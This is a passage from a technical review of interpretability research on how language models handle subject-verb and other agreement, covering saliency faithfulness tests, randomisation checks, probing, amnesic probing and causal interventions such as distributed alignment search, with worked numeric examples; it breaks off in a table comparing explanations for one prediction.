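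Syneval is the cleanest of the four in this respect, because each opening has one singular and one plural noun, and the subject is the one that matches the correct verb. But the transformer's probe predicted the right number in only 59% of these openings, where guessing gives 50%, and the other two models did no better. SmoothGrad passed on 88% of the transformer's correct predictions and 92% of its wrong ones. This is decent evidence that the scores reflect the probe's decision, but much weaker evidence that they would pick out the subject in a model that handles such sentences well, because this one hardly did.

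### Do the scores stay the same when they should?

Ding and Koehn measure faithfulness by consistency under changes that should leave the model's way of deciding intact. One test replaces nouns, as when "nun" becomes "woman". The other replaces the model with a smaller one trained to reproduce its output, a procedure called distillation. Both use the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores over all the words, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. The figures below are for the predictions that count as correct:

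| Model and method | New nouns: Syneval | New nouns: Winobias | Distilled: PTB | Distilled: Syneval | Distilled: CoNLL | Distilled: Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| QRNN, plain gradient | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
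| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Transformer, plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The LSTM's SmoothGrad scores passed the plausibility test on 95% of Syneval and 98% of Winobias, but they correlated at only 0.07 to 0.45 with the scores of a distilled LSTM that had one layer fewer. The transformer's SmoothGrad scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.69 with those of its distilled version, even though that version had only 4 of the original 16 layers.

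Saliency scores can have high plausibility and low consistency because the plausibility test compares only the nouns' scores. Suppose that for "The consultant that loves the parents" the full model gives "that" a score of 0.4, "consultant" 0.3, "parents" 0.1 and the other words 0. The distilled model gives the 0.4 to "The" instead of "that", and its other scores are the same. "Consultant" scores higher than "parents" in both models, so both pass the test, but the correlation between their scores is −0.04. Someone looking for the most important word would get "that" from the full model and "The" from the distilled one.

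A low correlation may also reflect a real difference in how the outputs are computed. A distilled model produces outputs similar to the original's but may compute them differently, in which case faithful scores should differ too. This objection applies less to the test with new nouns, which keeps the same model, though even the same model might treat "woman" and "nun" differently.

Scores can also fail in the opposite way, by being relatively stable but implausible. For the QRNN on Winobias, the plain gradient was the most stable method when the nouns changed (0.57), but it passed the plausibility test only 24% of the time. Ding and Koehn conclude that scores are trustworthy only when they do well on both kinds of test. Of their nine combinations of model and method, only the transformer with SmoothGrad did well on both across all four sets, though a correlation of 0.6 still leaves much of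 the pattern unexplained.

They also warn against assuming that a result for one model holds for another. When the distilled QRNN had one layer fewer, the Integrated Gradients score rose from 80% to 98% on Syneval's plausibility test, and from 0.45 to 0.73 when the nouns were changed. Among smaller transformers that varied in depth, width and number of attention heads, they found no clear pattern in which method worked best. These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so the ranking of methods is weak evidence about current models, but the procedure for testing the methods carries over much better.

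### Randomised models

If a saliency method gives much the same scores for a trained network and one with random weights, the scores can't explain anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

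Plain gradient maps changed when layers of the network were randomized, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, stayed the same however many layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the sizes of the scores still correlated with the original ones. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. This happens because both methods multiply the slopes by the input. Even if the slopes are noise, the product is zero wherever the input is zero and tends to be large wherever the input is large, so the sizes follow the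 outline of the picture while the signs are random.

In text, a word with a long vector could get a large score from any model for the same reason, so explanations that show only the size of the scores may mislead. This problem matters less for Ding and Koehn's plausibility results, because scores that didn't depend on the model's decision couldn't pass their test on both correct and wrong predictions.

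Later studies disagree about what the randomisation tests establish. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found, on images, that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified during backpropagation is sensitive to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the data. When it used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, so its earlier failure may have been due as much to the pictures as to the method. Passing also proves little, because a method that assigned fresh random numbers each time would give different maps for the two networks too.

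### Networks with known mechanisms

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four small LSTMs by hand to know what each network relied on. Each solved its task perfectly by a known procedure. One network counts letters to decide whether a string has more a's than b's. Two others detect whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a followed at any distance by a b. The last reads a string of brackets and predicts the next closing bracket, which depends only on the most recent bracket still open.

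The bracket task resembles subject-verb agreement, where the verb must match its subject and not some other noun. In "(()[", the next closing bracket must be "]" because "[" is the last bracket still open. The right explanation therefore gives "[" the largest score.

Hao tested erasure, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation, and each produced some wrong explanations. On the counting task, erasure, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave a and b opposite signs, as expected. On "aacb", which contains an a followed by a b, some methods highlighted the irrelevant c and some left out one of the a's. The gradient methods gave visibly different scores for networks that compute almost the same function in different ways. Relevance propagation sometimes returned zeros for a whole string because of rounding.

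Crediting the c is plainly wrong, but missing one a is more debatable. Either a is enough to complete the pair with b, so a score of zero for one of them can be correct for the same reason as in "These casseroles".

Hao's networks are also unusual. To make the procedures exact, Hao set the LSTM's gates, which control what it stores and forgets, almost fully open or shut. A small change in the input then has almost no effect on a gate, so gradients don't capture a word's influence through it. Trained networks may be less extreme. Still, the experiment shows that a method can misrepresent a network of a few units that works perfectly, which makes it hard to trust the method's scores for a network with billions of units.

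### What the same scores can hide

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that some saliency methods can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves, even if they satisfy all their own requirements. The theorems apply to methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change from the baseline, and linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages over the orders in which words can be added. The theorems also assume a moderately rich range of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

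"These casseroles" illustrates the difficulty. Let x₁ and x₂ again be the strengths with which the two words register as plural. Here are three possible models:

| Preference for the plural verb | Integrated Gradients, each word | Preference after deleting one word |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

The first model needs only one of the words, the second adds up their contributions, and the third needs both. Given the full sentence, all three have the same preference and the same saliency scores. From the scores alone, you can't tell whether deleting "these" would change nothing or remove the preference.

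The theorems show that a method can fail for some possible model, but they don't establish how often it fails. It may still work for a particular trained model, and tests such as Ding and Koehn's can provide evidence that it does. The theorems don't apply to SmoothGrad because it isn't complete, but this doesn't show that SmoothGrad is reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise researchers to state exactly what they want to find out, and note that running the model repeatedly can then work better than a complex saliency method. For agreement, the test is often as simple as replacing "keys" with "key". Saliency scores are more useful when there are many candidate words and researchers don't know which ones to test.

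### Tests that reward keeping more words

Some tests remove words according to their scores and check whether the model's output changes, without assuming that the subject is the right answer. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a serious flaw in one such test for models that generate text word by word.

The test, called Soft-NS, keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to its saliency score (between 0 and 1) and otherwise sets it to zero. The closer the model's output stays to the original, the better the result. A method with higher scores overall therefore keeps more of the text, and this alone improves its result. Huang and Chan correct for it by raising each score s to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same share π of the m words on average:

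(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π.

Take four words with scores of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which keep 0.6 words on average. With α = 0.35 they become about 0.66, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45, which keep two words and leave the order unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat this for shares from 5% to 95% and summarise the results by the area under the curve. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, the correction changed the ranking considerably:

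| Scores | Words kept on average | Original result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

The last two columns use different scales, so only their rankings can be compared. In the original test, random numbers scored higher than every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM. After the correction, random numbers ranked last, and Value Zeroing rose from last place to second.

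The corrected results are still poor for several methods. A companion test removes the high-scoring words, which should disrupt the output. Averaged over five tasks, random scores did better on this test than attention weights and Value Zeroing on Llama, and better than the plain gradient and gradient times input on Mistral-7B. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, but an independent comparison would be more convincing. None of the tasks concerned agreement, and in most of them several parts of the text may support the same answer, so removing a few important words may have little effect. Agreement with a single cue should be an easier case, and the corrected test would be worth running on it.

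### Faithful to which change?

Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroed vectors may still be unlike anything the model has met in natural text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this problem part of their definition of faithfulness. A saliency explanation is faithful, they propose, only relative to a set of interventions, and it must meet two conditions. The scores must predict the effect of the interventions within a stated tolerance ξ,

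|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ,

where Δℓ is the observed change in the output score and Δ̂ℓ the change that the explanation implies. They call this agreement, though it has nothing to do with the grammatical kind. The other condition, validity, is that training must have prepared the model for the changed inputs.

Gradients may fail to predict what happens when a word is removed. Deletion measures the effect of this large change directly, but a model trained without blanks may react to the blank itself rather than to the loss of the word. Madsen and colleagues argue for changing the training. Their company's model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked words, so a missing word is a normal input for it. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their diagnosis of the problem with deletion doesn't depend on their product.

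For a model with ordinary training, one can replace the missing word with plausible alternatives. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of the model's response given the full text with its average probability over everything that could have stood in the word's place, weighted by how likely each alternative is in that context. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.20 after "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose also that 30% of the likely alternatives to "keys" are plural and 70% are singular, and that the probability of "are" is still 0.20 after the plural ones but only 0.02 after the singular ones. The average is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074, so "keys" gets a score of log(0.20 / 0.074), or about 1.0.

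This avoids blanks, but redundant cues are still a problem. After "These", nearly all the likely alternatives to "casseroles" are plural too, so "casseroles" would score close to zero for its number. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on only seven prompts, and they say they make no claim about how the model reaches its decision.

Exchanging "keys" for "key" is simpler and comes close to meeting the validity condition, since both openings are ordinary English. The gradient at "keys" predicts that the log ratio of "are" to "is" will change by

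g · (x_key − x_keys),

where g is the gradient and the x's are the two word vectors. If the prediction is −0.9 but the log ratio in fact falls from 1.5 to −1.1, a change of −2.6, the gradient has missed most of the effect. A prediction of −2.4 would be within a tolerance of 0.5. This check doesn't assume that the subject is the right answer, and it also changes the number of the noun while leaving most of its meaning alone, which deleting the word does not.

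## Does a model use what a probe can read?

A probe with high accuracy shows that a model's vectors contain a piece of information, but the later layers may not use it. Researchers can test this by comparing many models to see whether those with better probe scores also make fewer grammatical mistakes. A more direct test is to change the information inside a single model and check whether its choice of verb changes, though only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed intervene in this way.

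### Probe scores and test scores in 32 models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared probe scores with BLiMP accuracy in 32 open-weight models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained three probes to read the dependency tree, using about 40,000 newspaper sentences. The first was the structural probe. The second, the orthogonal probe, works the same way but can only rotate the vectors and stretch them along each axis. The third, the head-word probe, picks the word that each word depends on, so it must also get the direction of each link right. The probes usually read the tree best from a layer in the first half of the model.

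They then ran the probes on the grammatical sentence of each BLiMP pair and fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

y = β₀ + β₁x + ε.

Here y is a model's BLiMP accuracy, x is the share of tree links that the probe gets right, and ε is the error term. If the models relied on the trees that the probes find, the slope β₁ should be clearly positive.

| Probe | All of BLiMP | Subject-verb agreement | Reflexive pronouns |
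|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 (p = 0.117) | −0.108 (p = 1.0) | 0.165 (p = 0.019) |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 (p = 0.157) | −0.119 (p = 1.0) | 0.173 (p = 0.002) |
| Head-word | 0.000 (p = 0.998) | −0.205 (p = 1.0) | 0.102 (p = 1.0) |

The structural probe's slope of 0.133 means a model whose probe finds 10 percentage points more links scores 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. If there were no relation, a slope at least this far from zero would turn up in about 12% of such comparisons. For subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect the tree to help, all three slopes are slightly negative and far from significant.

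Reflexive pronouns are the exception, but Agarwal and colleagues suspect a coincidence because of results from a control probe. They trained this probe to recover the distances between words in GloVe, an older set of vectors that gives each word the same vector in every context. Its performance depends on the general quality of a model's vectors but hardly on syntax. It still predicted accuracy on BLiMP's irregular word forms (slope 0.287, p = 0.009), so a single significant correlation can mislead. But the control probe did not predict accuracy on reflexive pronouns, and adding it to the regression left the structural probe's slope at 0.168. The control therefore does not explain the result for reflexive pronouns, though that result could still be a coincidence.

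Agarwal and colleagues ran a finer test, which looked only at the link that should matter in each sentence. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", for example, the model needs to connect "aggravate" with "prints" and not with "vase". The test covered two difficult sets of sentence pairs on agreement and two on question words, and checked whether the structural probe found the decisive link and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence of the same pair. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. Unrelated outcomes could match about as often. For example, if the probe found the link in 60% of sentences and the model was right on 80% of pairs, the two would match by chance in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of cases.

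Whole trees were little better at predicting which sentences models got right. Only 8 of the 67 BLiMP sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the sentences they got right than for those they got wrong.

### What the comparison can show

Differences between models are weak evidence about what happens inside any one of them. Suppose that a small model and a large model both use the subject's number every time, but the small one stores it in a simpler form, so a linear probe reads it with 95% accuracy in the small model and 85% in the large one. If the large model makes fewer mistakes, the better probe score goes with the worse test score. Conversely, a larger model may score better on both the probe and the test without using the directions that the probe finds. The 32 models also include close relatives, such as four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, so they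 amount to fewer than 32 independent observations.

The comparisons of sentences within each model avoid these problems, so they are the stronger part of the study. But they use a probe for the sentence's tree, which identifies "keys" as the subject of the verb without marking it as plural. A model could retain the information that "keys" is plural to the end of "The keys to the cabinet" without storing the tree as a set of distances. Diego-Simón and colleagues had also found that structural probes tend to link the verb to both nouns, so the probe may have caused some of the mismatches.

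Agarwal and colleagues conclude that tests such as BLiMP remain the best measure of what a model knows about syntax. Their results support using such tests rather than structural-probe scores to judge a model's grammar, but they are much weaker evidence against number probes. The study also includes no interventions, as its limitations section notes.

### Removing a property from the vectors

If a model uses the subject's number to choose a verb, it should choose the wrong verb form more often when that information is removed. It is hard to remove only the number and leave everything else in place. Iterative nullspace projection does this with a series of linear probes.

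The researcher trains a probe with the weight vector θ to read number from the vectors r, and then replaces each vector with

r′ = r − (θ · r / ‖θ‖²) θ.

This subtracts the part of r that lies along θ. If r is (3, 1) and θ is (1, 1), then θ · r is 4 and ‖θ‖² is 2, so r′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The product θ · r′ is now zero, as it would be for any other vector treated this way. The probe therefore gives the same answer for every noun.

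Number may still be readable in another direction. The researcher trains a new probe on the changed vectors, subtracts its direction as well, and repeats this until a new linear probe does no better than guessing. (The null space of a probe is the set of vectors for which θ · r is zero, and each step moves all the vectors into it.)

In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. The researcher runs the model on a sentence, erases the property from the vector at one position in one layer, and runs the remaining layers as usual. A fall in the model's accuracy suggests that it used the property, but any damage to the vector might have had the same effect. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions.

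The comparison with random directions shows that the effect isn't due simply to how many directions were removed. But the directions for grammatical number may also carry other information, such as whether a noun refers to a person, and losing that information could explain the effect. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can read, so a model that still performs well without the erased directions may be using the same information in a nonlinear form.

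### Where BERT needs the number

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied amnesic probing to a 12-layer version of BERT. They hid the verb in Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues and had BERT choose between the verb's singular and plural forms.

The first tests used ordinary probes, which could read a noun's number almost perfectly from its own vector in every layer. At the position of the hidden verb, they could not read the number before the first layer, because the placeholder for a hidden word is the same in every sentence. Accuracy there rose from layer to layer, and the number was almost fully readable by the middle of the model.

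Lasri and colleagues then erased the number, either at the subject or at the hidden verb. These are the resulting losses of accuracy on the verb, in percentage points:

| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Random directions at the subject | Number erased at the verb | Random directions at the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 32 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
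| 6 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 1 |

A loss of about 30 points is very large here, since always choosing the singular would be right about 68% of the time. Removing random directions did almost no damage, although Lasri and colleagues removed between 17 and 70 of the 768 at the subject.

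BERT therefore uses the number that the probes read, but only in some places. It relies on the number at the subject up to about layer 6, and at the verb from layer 10. At the subject in layer 10, a probe would still be almost perfectly accurate, but erasing what it reads doesn't make the model worse at choosing the verb, because the model has already moved the number elsewhere. Probing only that layer and position would find an encoding that the rest of the computation doesn't use, even though the model does use number to choose the verb.

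Layers 7 and 8 are harder to interpret. A probe can read grammatical number at both positions there, but erasing it from either one has little effect, probably because BERT has more than one copy. If the number is erased from the verb's position in layer 8, later layers can still get it from the subject or from other words. As with "These casseroles", erasing one copy may have no effect even if the model would fail after losing both.

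A further experiment by Lasri and colleagues supports this reading. When they blocked attention from the verb's position to the subject, accuracy fell by only about 10 points, even when the block covered many layers. When they blocked attention to the subject from every position, accuracy fell by up to 40 points, with the largest effect for layers 2 to 8. Most of the number information therefore reaches the verb through other words. The larger drop also suggests that BERT mostly can't manage with only words such as "these", which carry the same number as the subject. However, blocking all attention to the subject also withholds the noun's meaning, so the loss of number information may not account for the whole drop.

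BERT encodes number along different directions in nouns and in verbs. Erasing the verb directions at the subject did no harm, and neither did erasing the noun directions at the verb. These cross-tests are a better control than erasing random directions because each set of directions does encode number somewhere in the model.

Lasri and colleagues also trained a single probe on nouns and verbs together, and it could read number perfectly, even at the position of the hidden verb. But BERT's choice of verb hardly suffered when they erased the directions found with this mixed training set from that position, so perfect accuracy had not led them to the directions that BERT relies on there.

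Erasing number leaves a noun that is neither singular nor plural, which never occurs in BERT's ordinary input. A counterfactual intervention instead gives the vector the opposite value of a property. In 2021, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues used such interventions to study how models represent relative clauses, and reported that these representations have a causal effect on agreement. For example, in "The officers that the parents hate laugh", representing "parents" as part of a relative clause can help a model avoid matching "laugh" with it.

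### Exchanging one direction between two sentences

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tested the directions found by probes on a much wider range of grammar. Its 29 tasks use pairs of sentence openings that differ in one respect and call for different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" calls for "is", while "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". Similarly, "John walked because" calls for "he", and "Jane walked because" calls for "she". Other tasks concern reflexive pronouns, words such as "any", and questions. Both openings in a pair are grammatical, whereas each pair in BLiMP includes an ungrammatical sentence. The models tested were Pythia models of nine sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

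The intervention exchanges a single coordinate. Let h₁ be the vector for the first opening at some layer and position, h₂ the vector for the second opening at the same place, and a a direction of length 1. The new vector is

h′ = h₁ + [(h₂ − h₁) · a] a.

With h₁ = (2, 1), h₂ = (5, 3) and a = (1, 0), the result is (5, 1), which takes its component along a from the second sentence and the rest from the first. If a is the direction in which the model stores the subject's number, the exchange should turn "is" into "are" and change little else. For a linear probe, a is the probe's weight vector.

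The size of the effect is

log [ p(is) / p(are) × p′(are) / p′(is) ],

where p is the probability before the exchange and p′ the probability after it. Suppose that "is" had a probability of 0.10 and "are" 0.02, and that the exchange changes them to 0.02 and 0.08. The two ratios are then 5 and 4, their product is 20, and the effect is log 20, or about 3.0. A value of zero means that the exchange changed nothing about the choice. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the position with the largest average effect, and they then averaged over the layers. The score therefore rewards a method for finding one effective position in each layer.

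They compared the probe with several other ways of choosing a direction. The most powerful was distributed alignment search (DAS), which keeps the model fixed and adjusts a direction until the exchange makes the other sentence's next word as probable as possible. The probe is trained only to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, without using the model's output.

An effect obtained with DAS may therefore come from the search itself. To measure this, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by replacing the two next words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". Selectivity is again the real result minus the control result, but calculated from effects instead of accuracies.

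| Pythia model | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: random direction | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 0.02 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 0.05 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 0.03 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 0.01 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

In the billion-parameter model, exchanging the probe's direction changed the odds between the two words by a factor of about 39 (an effect of 3.66). Exchanging a random direction changed them by about 3%. The difference between the average vectors of the two kinds of sentence, which Li and Kim later used for grammaticality, had nearly as large an effect as the probe's direction, at 3.17. This is good evidence that linear probes often find directions that the model uses, even though they are not optimised to affect the output.

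DAS produced effects about three times as large as the probe's, but much of this advantage disappears when the control tasks are taken into account. In models with 160 million parameters or more, the probe was more selective than DAS. The probe's selectivity exceeds its effect because exchanging its direction sometimes made the arbitrary words in the control tasks less likely. These figures are averages over 29 tasks, only four of which test whether a verb or an ordinary pronoun matches an earlier noun, so the ranking might be different for agreement alone.

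Arora and colleagues also followed two of the harder tasks through the billion-parameter model's training. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any", "No" makes "any" possible. At first, the model moved this information straight to the position where it makes the prediction. Later in training, the information passed through "that" and the verbs in between. This indirect route resembles the one Lasri and colleagues found for number in BERT, although the model and the grammatical rule differ.

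### Can an intervention create the effect it finds?

An intervention can change the output along a path that the model never uses in normal operation. Take a model that ignores the subject's number and always prefers "is". Suppose its vectors have two coordinates. The first is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, but no later step reads it. The second is always 0 in ordinary text, but if it were ever to change, the output would respond strongly:

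log [ p(are) / p(is) ] = −1 + 4 × (second coordinate).

A singular subject gives the vector (−1, 0) and a plural one (1, 0), and the log ratio is −1 in both cases. Suppose we replace the singular vector's component along a = (0.71, 0.71), the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes, with the plural vector's component. The two vectors differ by (2, 0), which has a length of about 1.41 along a, and adding 1.41 × a to the singular vector gives (0, 1). The log ratio rises to 3 and the model writes "are". The model doesn't use the subject's number, but the exchange makes it appear to. A search that rewards any change in the output would probably pick such a direction.

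Makelov and colleagues raised arguments of this type in 2023 under the name "interpretability illusion", and Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. The worry is practical for DAS. Arora and colleagues found that DAS had an effect even in an untrained Pythia model with random weights.

In the example, exchanging the whole vector would expose the mistake. The singular sentence would get (1, 0), a vector the model computes for a plural subject, and the model would still prefer "is". Activation patching of entire vectors or components is therefore less prone to this mistake than searching for one direction. A linear probe would also avoid it. The second coordinate doesn't vary between singular and plural, so the probe would find only the first, and exchanging that would correctly have no effect.

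Another safeguard is to test interventions on new sentences, since those that need training can overfit. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) make this point in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, citing the reply by Wu and colleagues. They trained DAS on one set of words and templates and tested it on another, using questions and related constructions, mainly in the Pythia model with a billion parameters. DAS failed to generalise to the new material, while activation patching, which involves no training, located much the same components as before. Arora and colleagues tested DAS on new sentences built from the same templates as the training sentences, so their large effects may partly reflect those templates.

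Interventions can still provide evidence of use. The effects that Lasri and colleagues measured in BERT appeared in specific layers and disappeared when the intervention used random directions or those for the wrong part of speech. An accidental side path is unlikely to produce that pattern.

### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

If a model had learned a separate trick for each construction, different parts of it should respond to "these casseroles", "the keys are" and "the girls insulted themselves". In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit here is one number in a layer's output vector. For each of the 67 BLiMP sets, they selected the 1% of units whose activity at the last word was most clearly stronger for grammatical than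 for ungrammatical sentences.

The selection was stable. When they split a set into halves and selected units from each half separately, between 63% and 95% of the units were the same, where chance would give 1%. The next table gives the average overlap between the units for different sets:

| Type of agreement | With sets of the same type | With other types of agreement | With the rest of BLiMP |
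|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these casseroles") | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject and verb | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Reflexive pronoun and its noun | 23% | 15% | 6% |

Agreement was the only part of BLiMP with such a clear pattern, and no unit in any model belonged to all 67 sets, so the units seem to support something narrower than grammar in general but broader than one construction. In Gemma-3-4B, different languages also shared units for subject-verb agreement, and pairs with more similar syntax shared more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.46 over pairs from 57 languages.

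A control with odd word choices weakens the case somewhat. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs to change the meaning of sentences while keeping them grammatical, then selected the units that distinguished the original sentences from the changed ones. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, nearly as much as the 15% overlap between the units for reflexive pronouns and those for other types of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words of any kind.

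To test whether the models need these units, the researchers set them to zero and measured BLiMP accuracy on sentences they had not used for the selection. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, against 1.7 for the same number of random units. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.7 |
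| Phi-4-mini | 5.5 |
| Falcon3-3B | 5.3 |
| GPT2-XL | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.8 |

The causal evidence is good for Gemma and Mistral, but there is practically none for DeepSeek, even though its units passed the same selection. The models may differ in how many copies of the information they store. If DeepSeek stores several, losing one would again be harmless.

The units for each BLiMP set did affect accuracy on that set, so Kumon and Yanaka go too far when they object that work of this kind doesn't verify a causal effect on behaviour. But their objection does hold for the units shared across types of agreement. Nobody has removed only those units to see whether accuracy falls on all the types, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues accept that this test is still missing. The units also respond to whether a sentence contains an error, which becomes clear only at the verb or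 later, so they may not be the units that carry the subject's number to the verb.

Work on circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task, tries to study that earlier step more directly. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) reported that the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B is similar across languages. However, findings about small sets of units can be misleading. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traced the grammatical number of words like "this" and "these" to two neurons in BERT, but suppressing such neurons mostly shifted the probabilities without changing which word the model preferred.

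### Strengthening three attention heads

Most interventions damage a model and measure how much worse it performs. Kumon and Yanaka also tried the opposite. They had used activation patching on sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". With "who", the sentence can end at "liked", but with "that" it needs another word, such as "her". In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, three attention heads in the middle layers stood out for carrying the difference between "who" and "that" to the verb.

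They then multiplied the output of these three heads by a factor between 0.8 and 1.5 and ran the model on BLiMP. As expected, accuracy on sentences with missing objects mostly rose with the factor. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also improved, but only in sentences where a phrase or clause with a misleading noun separates the subject from the verb. The model also improved noticeably in several other areas, including quantifiers, words such as "any", and the rules for choosing between "him" and "himself".

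This evidence is unusually informative because the researchers chose the heads without using any agreement sentences. Many changes to a model lower its accuracy, but few raise it on sentences where agreeing with the nearest noun gives the wrong verb form. Accuracy also rose in other areas of grammar, so Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track more generally how the words of a sentence depend on each other. Their experiment doesn't establish what the heads transmit, though. The heads may carry the subject's number, or they may only help later layers identify the subject, in which case the number reaches the verb by another route.

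## Correct predictions that may not rest on the subject

After "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", the next verb has to be singular because its subject is "fact". Ding and Koehn found that a distilled transformer correctly predicts "singular", but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all give the highest score to "recovery", a singular noun that isn't the subject. Ding and Koehn say this contradicts the probing literature's assumption that a model that predicts the correct form has always relied on the grammatical cue.

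In Ding and Koehn's benchmark, the sentence counts as a success for all three methods, because the test only requires some singular noun to outscore the plural "years". The test also ignores "this", "was" and "a", which indicate the singular but are not nouns. Ding and Koehn excluded newspaper sentences in which the subject comes right before the verb, but they allowed sentences in which another noun with the verb's number comes there.

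### Why would "recovery" score highest?

The model may have used a shortcut and matched the verb to the nearest noun. It may have used several singular words, of which "recovery" had the most influence. The number of "fact" may already have passed into the representation at "recovery", where the model then read it. Or the saliency scores may be wrong. Each explanation predicts what should happen when one noun becomes plural:

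| Explanation | "fact" becomes "facts" | "recovery" becomes plural |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: nearest noun | still singular | changes to plural |
| Several redundant cues | still singular | still singular |
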